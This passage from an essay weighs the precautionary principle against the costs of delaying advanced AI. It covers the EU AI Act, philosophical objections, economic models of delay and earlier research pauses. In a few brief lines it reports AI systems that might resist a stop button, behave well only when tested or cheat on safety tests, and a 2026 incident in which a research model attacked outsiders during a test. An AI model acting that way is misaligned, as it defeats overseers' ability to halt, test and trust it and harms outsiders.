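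### How far the EU AI Act is precautionary

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes some precautionary measures, but its test for when they apply is much less precautionary. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets companies' duties according to how risky their systems are. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it, for example with a stop button. Yet the Commission's 2021 proposal for the law targeted systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". A precautionary law would also cover serious threats that nobody can yet confirm. The European Parliament had asked for something closer to this in 2017, when it called for safety evaluations of AI and robotics in line with the precautionary principle.

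Druzin and colleagues conclude that the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, and they doubt that a stop button would work on a system able to resist it. Their account understates the final law, which also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. That duty brings the Act closer to the mandatory form. But the Act is still far from the strong form, because developers do not have to prove that a frontier model is safe before they train it.

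## Objections to the principle and attempts to repair it

Few people object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to see the Rio version as a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before a government takes a cost-effective measure. Objections arise when people use precaution as a rule for choosing between policies.

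### Whether precaution forbids every course

The best-known objection is in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form leads "in no direction at all", because every available step, including inaction, creates its own risk.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to halt frontier model development. If it lets developers continue, they might lose control of a system. If it halts them, patients might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, or a country with fewer safeguards might take the lead. Licensing a few trusted companies could give those companies too much power, which is the danger LeCun fears most. None of these policies has been proven safe, so a principle that requires proof of safety would forbid all of them.

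One reply is to limit the rule to irreversible catastrophe. Sunstein notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. The narrower rule would treat deaths for want of a cure differently from extinction. Those deaths are a terrible loss, but the survivors can still develop the cure, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. Narrowing the rule helps only if halting AI development carries no comparable danger. If a ban drove the work into secret military laboratories, for example, even the narrow rule might forbid both halting development and continuing it.

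The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses this problem in his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* by requiring that the standard that recommends a precaution not also rule it out. Suppose officials restrict AI because a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead to catastrophe. They must also ask whether an equally plausible mechanism leads from the restriction to a catastrophe. A requirement to test dangerous models on isolated computers passes easily. A ban that one nuclear power enforced by bombing another's data centres would fail, because the bombing could plausibly start a nuclear war.

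Steel's requirement answers Sunstein's objection in most practical cases, since governments have many options between doing nothing and a total ban. If every option failed the requirement, officials would need a stricter standard of evidence or a higher threshold of harm before they could use the principle to make a decision.

### Peterson's incoherence proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson once defended the precautionary principle against the charge that it is ill-defined. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues argued that it is no vaguer than other decision principles and that practice could make it precise. Peterson later argued, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), that no version of the principle could reasonably guide decisions that may lead to "fatal" outcomes, by which he means any outcomes bad enough to trigger it.

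His main theorem shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, choose the other. This applies only when the fatal outcomes are not negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs.** If a change makes a good outcome less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
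- **Dominance.** Do not prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order.** Rank all the options, and do so consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The conflict is mainly between the first two conditions. Suppose two AI research plans could each lead to a modest new treatment, a cure for most cancers, or a catastrophe. The bold plan is more likely than the careful one to produce the cure, but it also raises the likelihood of catastrophe enough for the precaution condition to apply. That condition requires choosing the careful plan, however much the bold one improves the chance of a cure. But if the likelihood of catastrophe can be traded against ordinary benefits, the bold plan must sometimes be just as good. The proof relies only on judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, not on exact probabilities.

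Boyer-Kassem (2017) gave three replies in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* The first is that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes, while precaution matters most when they cannot. For example, people choosing refrigerant gases did not foresee damage to the ozone layer.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that the trade-off condition assumes ordinary benefits can compensate for any outcome, however bad. Believers in precaution deny this, so it is no surprise that adding the condition to their view produces a contradiction.

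His remaining reply concerns a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. One repair method could kill the team in only one way, while the other could kill it in many ways that are each less likely but together more likely. Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each method, so it favours the second method, which is more dangerous and which no sensible advocate of precaution would favour.

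Peterson suggested that he could extend his theorem to values with no common scale, while Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his own objections. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then extended the theorem in this way. His version drops dominance and total order, and allows for likelihoods that cannot be compared and values that cannot be ranked. It also avoids the problem of the repair team, because it considers the total likelihood of a single catastrophic outcome.

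Stewart's trade-off condition is very weak, requiring only one case in which the option sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe is still acceptable. This almost immediately contradicts his precaution condition, which says that such an option is never acceptable. An advocate of caution can avoid the contradiction by refusing every such trade-off, but few would want to. Anyone who would let AI research continue under safeguards, accepting some added danger for the sake of medicine, has already accepted such a trade-off. Precaution can therefore serve only alongside a second rule.

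### A rule in two steps

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. Officials first collect all the reasonable estimates of the danger and keep only the options that are best under at least one of them. From these, they choose the option with the highest expected value under its least favourable estimate. The second step is a form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

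The numbers in this example are invented. Full-speed development is worth 100 if it goes well, development in stages is worth 80, and stopping is worth 0. Reasonable estimates of the chance of catastrophe at full speed range from 1% to 10%, and developing in stages cuts that chance by 90%. The table gives the expected value of each option at the low and high estimates, for two views of how bad a catastrophe would be.

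| Option | Catastrophe worth −1,000 (low, high) | Catastrophe worth −10,000 (low, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 89, −10 | −1, −910 |
| In stages | 79, 69 | 70, −21 |
| Stop | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If a catastrophe is worth −1,000, stopping is never the best choice, so the first step eliminates it and the second favours development in stages. If a catastrophe is worth −10,000, the first step eliminates full speed instead, and the second favours stopping.

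The rule is coherent, but people who agree about the probabilities can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. The zeros for stopping are also generous, because they leave out any dangers of stopping itself.

### Tiny probabilities and the argument from ruin

Another objection is that very unlikely dangers could determine all policy. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting the future generations who would never be born raises the figure enormously. Opponents of any project could then stop it by imagining a large enough disaster.

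Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, accept something close to this conclusion, but only for the narrow class of harms that are irreversible and spread through a whole system. They call these problems of ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and can no longer play. For ordinary, local harms, they recommend the usual cost-benefit analysis. They treat nuclear energy mostly as an ordinary risk and genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin. They do not discuss AI, but a loss of control that led to extinction would clearly be ruin.

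Part of their argument is that small risks accumulate when repeated. If each exposure carries the same independent probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in 10,000 per frontier model, the chance would be about 10% after 1,000 models and 63% after 10,000. A policy of going ahead each time would eventually end in disaster, even though each decision might look reasonable.

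The calculation assumes that the danger stays the same with each new model. If safety work halved it each time, starting from one in 10,000, the total risk could never exceed one in 5,000. The argument from repetition is therefore a good reason to insist that the danger from each generation of AI fall over time, but not a reason to rule out all risk. That requirement is hard to meet if the models are also becoming more capable.

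Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit, however unlikely ruin is. But the same argument would count against stopping AI if that also left some chance of extinction, perhaps from an engineered disease that AI could have helped to defeat. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and comparing them could not show which is better. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that natural dangers are practically negligible because life has survived them for 3 billion years, but human-made diseases have no such record.

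They also do not accept a record without disasters as evidence against a danger of ruin. That is sensible when there would be no recovering from the first failure, but it makes their claims very hard to test. By this standard, twelve more years of harvests without disaster do not weaken their case against modified crops.

Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, avoid infinite negative values by ranking options first by how unlikely they make catastrophe, and using ordinary benefits only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, shows that this rule can let one unreliable expert change a government's decision. In his example, a government is about to decide against a lockdown because its health experts agree that the number of intensive care patients will stay just below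 the level it considers catastrophic. Then a notoriously unreliable expert predicts one more patient. Because the government thinks there is some chance that he is right, no economic benefit, however large, can now justify staying open.

Extinction is a clearer threshold than a number of patients, and Stefánsson grants that it may differ in kind from near-extinction. This makes the threshold less arbitrary in the case of AI. But the problem of the eccentric remains, because any extra chance of extinction, however small, would still outweigh every other consideration.

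The usual defence is to ignore dangers below some minimum probability. In his earlier paper, Stefánsson found that officials who do this may approve each of several products and yet find the whole group too dangerous. For example, a hundred AI models with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each would together carry a chance of about 1%. If officials instead disregard small differences in danger, their preferences can become inconsistent. They might choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

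An AI regulator could reduce the first problem by setting a limit on the total danger from all models, though nobody yet knows how to measure the danger from even one. Until then, Resnik's plausibility test is more useful than a numerical minimum, because it rules out merely imagined disasters but not loss of control.

### Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case

Maximin is a poor rule for daily life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in the 1970s that someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. In a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He took these three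 conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added that the outcomes must be realistic, to exclude far-fetched scenarios.

Advanced AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, since researchers' estimates of catastrophe differ widely and there are no past cases to test them against. Cyberattacks by AI agents meet it less clearly, since there are now incidents to count.

Some philosophers would give the worst cases extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, calls this attitude risk-avoidance and thinks it is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If she is right, better forecasts would not by themselves make caution unreasonable.

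The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. The minimum here is roughly life with the AI that already exists, and many people care a great deal about improving on that. A patient with an incurable disease would probably care about cures that might arrive decades sooner. The minimum is also not fully guaranteed, because a world that stopped developing AI would still face war and pandemics.

Advocates of caution can reply that most benefits would be postponed rather than lost, although people who died in the meantime would still miss them. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the precaution. If a safety test delays a model by two months, the loss is small and many people could accept it. A permanent ban would give up everything that superintelligence might ever achieve. Gardiner's conditions therefore support tests and staged development much better than a permanent ban.

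Extinction would meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and so would a permanent loss of control for most people. But the comparison of worst outcomes must also favour the cautious option. If an international ban required a world authority with unlimited powers of surveillance, its worst outcome might be a lasting tyranny.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and describes several precautionary practices in navigation that do not fit on a scale from weak to strong. This seems true of the word "precaution", which covers anything from carrying a spare life jacket to imposing a moratorium. A government can accept this and still use Gardiner's conditions to decide when its choice should depend mainly on the worst case.

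Although Sunstein criticized the principle, he also wanted special treatment for the worst dangers. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where regulators face a potential catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities. Regulators should identify the worst cases and act against them, but also count the costs of acting and any new dangers it creates, and prefer the cheapest measure that works. Unlike Gardiner's principle, Sunstein's does not require people to be nearly indifferent to the gains, so it fits AI more easily. But it gives little guidance on how much cost is too much.

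### The innovation principle

Opponents of precaution in AI often appeal to an "innovation principle". *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes a dispute with positions ranging from strict precaution to having governments promote development with as little regulation as possible.

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued for the second approach in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that receives funding from technology companies. They held that precaution harms progress in AI because rules based on speculative harms make AI more expensive and delay its reaching the people it could help. They wanted governments to encourage new uses and deal with problems as they arise. This is good advice for products whose faults appear early and are easy to correct, but it fails for harms that nobody can correct afterwards, the kind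 that most worries advocates of caution.

The economist Kim Kaivanto tried to reconcile the two sides. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that their weak forms are compatible because both require governments to count two kinds of mistake. A regulator can wrongly block an innovation that would have been beneficial, or wrongly allow one that turns out to be harmful. Kaivanto compares the expected cost of the first mistake with that of the second:

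expected cost of wrongful prohibition ÷ expected cost of wrongful permission

The regulator should show a red light and block the innovation if the ratio is small enough, and show a green light and allow it if the ratio is large enough. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator waits and monitors. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of limited length and scale, can keep the possible harm small while officials and companies learn more about the ratio.

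This method is useful because a regulator who counts only accidents will block too much, while one who counts only lost products will allow too much. But it requires expected costs, which nobody can calculate with confidence under deep uncertainty. Kaivanto accepts that sandboxes are ill-suited to foundation models, the general-purpose models that include frontier models. These models have so many possible uses that nobody can credibly identify the costs of a wrong decision. The method therefore works better for a medical chatbot or a delivery robot than for the systems that make people fear a singularity.

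### Acting while the specialists disagree

Rubin starts with policymakers, who usually cannot judge a technical dispute. Some specialists expect machines soon to design, build and operate other machines, while others consider this science fiction. Waiting for them to agree could take decades. Rubin compares this to climate change, on which he says specialists disagreed for about 30 years. During that time, governments could have invested in renewable energy, public transport and more efficient buildings. These would have reduced the damage if the warnings were right and been worth having even if they were wrong.

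His own proposals for the singularity address mass unemployment, but the same reasoning supports measures against loss of control. Repairing vulnerable software would hinder human criminals as well as escaped AI agents, and a duty to report incidents would be useful even if AI never became superintelligent. Officials can adopt such measures without deciding which specialists are right. But these measures may not be enough. Repairing software is unlikely to stop a superintelligence, and some stronger measures, such as halting a large training run, have few benefits unless the danger is real.

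### What a workable version would require

A combination of Steel's and Stewart's proposals survives the objections best. It applies when a plausible mechanism could lead to an irreversible catastrophe whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. The government should then choose the measure that best limits the worst case, as long as that measure meets the standard of evidence used to justify it and is the best choice on at least one reasonable estimate of the danger.

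If a developer wanted its newest model to do most of the research for the next one, officials would first list the ways the project could lead to catastrophe and the ways each possible restriction could, and hold both lists to the same standard of evidence. They would use a range of estimates from specialists who disagree, rather than picking one number or discarding inconvenient ones. They would also keep a running total of the risk from every project they had approved. They could start immediately on incident reporting and better computer security, which would be worth having in any case.

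Like the mandatory form of the principle, this version would often let the project proceed in stages, but officials who thought a catastrophe bad enough might refuse, as the invented numbers show. No rule of choice can make that judgement for them. They would have to say openly how much benefit they would give up for a given reduction in the danger, so that the people who would bear the losses can dispute it.

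## Whether delay is worth its cost

Premise 5 is that the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks. People can accept this without accepting the precautionary principle, because ordinary decision theory sometimes favours waiting too. It compares options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Waiting can have the highest expected value when a decision is hard to reverse and people expect to know more later.

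### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the French economist Claude Henry developed the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher applied it to environmental decisions, such as whether to dam a valley. Since a government can postpone the dam but can't recover the valley after flooding it, leaving the valley alone has extra value if new information might change the decision.

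The same reasoning applies to a technology that might cause a catastrophe. In this invented example, success is worth 100, catastrophe is worth −1,000 and delay subtracts 5. There is an 80% chance that the technology is safe and a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, catastrophe is as likely as success, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
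| Proceed now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, and proceed only if it is safe | 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and proceed anyway | −10 − 5 = −15 |
| Never proceed | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice here if it brings knowledge, and otherwise the worst. The result also depends on the size of the loss from catastrophe. Waiting to learn gives up 5 through delay and another 10 by forgoing the chance that a dangerous technology would have succeeded anyway. It saves a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, so it is better than proceeding now only if that loss is above 150. If the loss were only 100, proceeding now would be worth 80 and would be better than waiting.

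Nobody can justify the 20% chance of danger in the case of AI, but it is possible to calculate how high the chance must be for waiting to be better than proceeding. With a loss of 1,000 and a delay that reveals whether the technology is dangerous, the threshold is about 1.1%. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore still agree to wait.

They would have more trouble agreeing on whether the delay would reveal if the technology is safe. Suppose a test never rejects a safe technology but catches a dangerous one only half the time. Waiting for the result is then worth 30 instead of 75. If the test caught fewer than one dangerous technology in six, never proceeding would be better than relying on it. AI tests could be this poor if models behave well only when they detect a test. Developers could also use the time to make the technology safer. If they halved the chance of catastrophe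 without learning whether the technology was safe, waiting would be worth 40.

In a 2003 paper on the economics of the precautionary principle, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich examined when the prospect of learning more justifies restraint. It does not when people can easily repair any harm, because they can proceed and correct their mistakes later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to handle most uses of AI this way.

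### What delay could cost

Advocates of speed think the cost of delaying AI would be much higher than the 5 in the example. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths that superintelligence would have prevented.

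In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic and has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI, although he makes this prediction in an essay that argues for slowing down.

Delay would also hold back growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a case where AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. At those rates, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 7% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. The loss would matter most to poor people, for whom extra income does the most good.

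AI might also reduce other dangers. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

These losses are serious, but they include only what the postponed systems would have added, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new medicines need long clinical trials. If specialised medical AI could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die because of a delay, and he accepts that much longer delays could then be best.

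### Learning before everyone adopts a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In the model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries could not then switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harmed learning.

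In their main example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the new technology would then be stuck with it, and would suffer yearly damage worth one to five times what they produce. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one lies ahead, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

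Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the last industry should switch after about 40 years. If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, the last industry should switch after almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when things go wrong, and because faster progress makes the distant future so rich that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. This result requires the damage to be large, a condition added in the 2024 version of the paper.

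Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

The model assumes that people learn at the same speed however many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, slower adoption also means slower learning, and waiting is less attractive. The calculation also works only if the technology improves at a rate below the one at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example, so it leaves out the explosive growth that worries advocates of caution. And the model covers only adoption, not dangers that arise during development. The results therefore support gradually introducing AI into schools and hospitals more than delaying its development.

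### Growth against extinction

In Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but each year also brings a small chance that it kills everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, more than the gain, so it is best never to run the AI at all.

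As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures both how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people and how much they dislike risk.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
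|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The table shows that people who agree about the danger can differ greatly over how much of it to accept. It is not a forecast, since Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up". When γ is 2 or more, even a singularity with infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble. At γ = 2, on a scale where death is worth 0 and an average American life today is worth 6, a life with infinite wealth is worth only 7, so the gamble is not worth taking if the chance of extinction is more than one in seven.

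Longer life is different because it is what extinction takes away. In a later talk, Jones (2025) found that if AI halved death rates, a 25% risk could be acceptable even to people who strongly dislike risk. For example, a death rate of 1% a year and a discount rate of 1% a year give this figure. Remaining life is then worth 50 years before the death rate halves and about 67 after, and a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about 50. The case for speed therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on its financial ones.

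The model compares using AI with never using it, and it treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, so it cannot show whether a pause would help. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended it to include safety progress during a pause, but later found an error in the code behind the results on pauses. The corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

Governments can also spend money on safety instead of delaying AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers typically place on each life saved, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the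 United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

### Bostrom's surgery

Hunt and Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient should accept some risk, but may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

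His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. It counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it carries a risk of extinction r, it raises life expectancy when (1 − r) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this measure.

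That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom gives reasons to hope for cures and rejuvenation, but no evidence that they would come quickly or work that well.

Bostrom's next model allows for delay and assumes that safety research lowers the danger by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The table gives the waiting times he finds best for several starting levels of danger.

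| Yearly fall in the danger | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Roughly, people should keep waiting while another year of research would lower the danger by more than their own chance of dying that year, which is about 2.5% in the model. The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

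Other assumptions can change the answer. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a system exists that people can study directly. In one of his scenarios, the danger at first falls at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause once the system exists is often between a few months and a little over a year. It can even make sense to develop the system sooner so that this productive period starts earlier. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

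This advice assumes that the danger begins at launch, but in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's research model attacked outsiders during a test. A company could also start an intelligence explosion by using the new system for its own research during the pause. The period when safety researchers could learn most may therefore be dangerous too, and reaching it sooner would leave less time to prepare.

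Bostrom also modelled safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In this model, people do better if they use the test results to choose when to launch than if they fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average danger at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the danger. But these gains depend on the system being unable to cheat on its tests.

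The best date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want superintelligence sooner. If governments gave extra weight to people who are badly off, the best date would be earlier still. But people in similar positions can disagree because they judge the danger differently. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

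Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what governments should do. A real pause might come too early, turn into a permanent ban, or leave development to rivals who do not wait.

### Future generations and the pace of safety research

Bostrom's models leave out everyone not yet born. He took a very different view of delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which, as he now summarises it, shows that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of that future on average, as much as 10 million years of delay would lose.

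On this view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a rule that the best time to launch is when safety research stops lowering the danger from AI faster than those other dangers build up. The table applies this rule and Bostrom's model to an AI danger that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The yearly chances of extinction from other causes are invented, and the calculation assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove them.

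| Who counts | Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Best wait | Danger at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Not counted separately | 8 months | 19% |
| All future generations | 1% | 8 years | 9% |
| All future generations | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |

Counting future generations can lengthen the justified delay from months to decades. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, and noted that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

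Considering future generations does not always strengthen the case for caution. In Jones's model it makes no difference, because growth benefits them as much as extinction harms them. It supports delay only if the delay postpones the benefits of AI instead of cancelling them. A permanent ban could cancel them, so *Astronomical Waste* supports a long delay much more strongly than a ban.

Some philosophers deny that people who may never exist have any claim on those alive now. Many people who share this view would still consider human extinction worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because it would also end families, cultures and shared projects that they want to continue. Bostrom's models count only years of life and their quality, so they leave this loss out. Anyone who cares about that loss should be willing to wait longer than his tables suggest.

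Safety research has to make much less progress to justify a delay if we count all future generations than if we count only people alive today, but its pace matters either way. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%. If only people alive today count, then under Bostrom's basic assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk below about 7.8%. If all future generations count and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, the delay only has to lower the risk below 9.9%.

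Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. If a one-year delay halved a 10% risk, it would clearly be worthwhile even for people alive today, but if halving the risk took two years, the benefit to them would barely offset the harm of waiting. Nobody has yet measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and the mixed evidence on alignment does not show progress this fast.

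Premise 5 is therefore easiest to defend for short delays in which researchers run a test or fix a known fault, and the result determines whether development continues. The case for a longer delay requires research that keeps making AI safer, as well as either a high estimate of the danger or some concern for future generations.

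## What happened when earlier technologies were treated with caution

The history of other technologies offers a partial check on premises 5 and 6. Researchers can find out how long people held back, whether they kept to their agreements and what they gave up. It is harder to find out what they prevented, because when a feared disaster never happens, either the precaution worked or the danger was small all along.

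### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some scientists feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous germ. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, one worry was that altered *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories, might spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The letter had no legal force, but scientists widely accepted the moratorium.

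About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began to relax them in 1978, as no evidence of harm had appeared.

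The general pause lasted about seven months. It did not stop an industry from growing, and American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, even after the rules were loosened, so the strictest rules probably prevented little. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart work by agreement with little disruption, but not that they averted a disaster.

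Conditions favoured the organisers, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and companies had hardly entered the field. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg argued that scientists should settle such rules as early as possible, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated the work.

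### Virus research and edited babies

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* traces this decision to a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories.

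The pause lasted just over three years. It ended on 19 December 2017, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), when the health department began to put such projects through a special review before deciding whether to fund them. As at Asilomar, research restarted under conditions, but these applied only to work the department paid for. Experts told CIDRAP for its article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that important questions remained open, such as how to publish dangerous results responsibly.

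The pause was also incomplete. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout. Some scientists lost years of work, while critics still doubted that the benefits of the research exceeded the danger. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an outbreak. The debate over this research continues, partly because people still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

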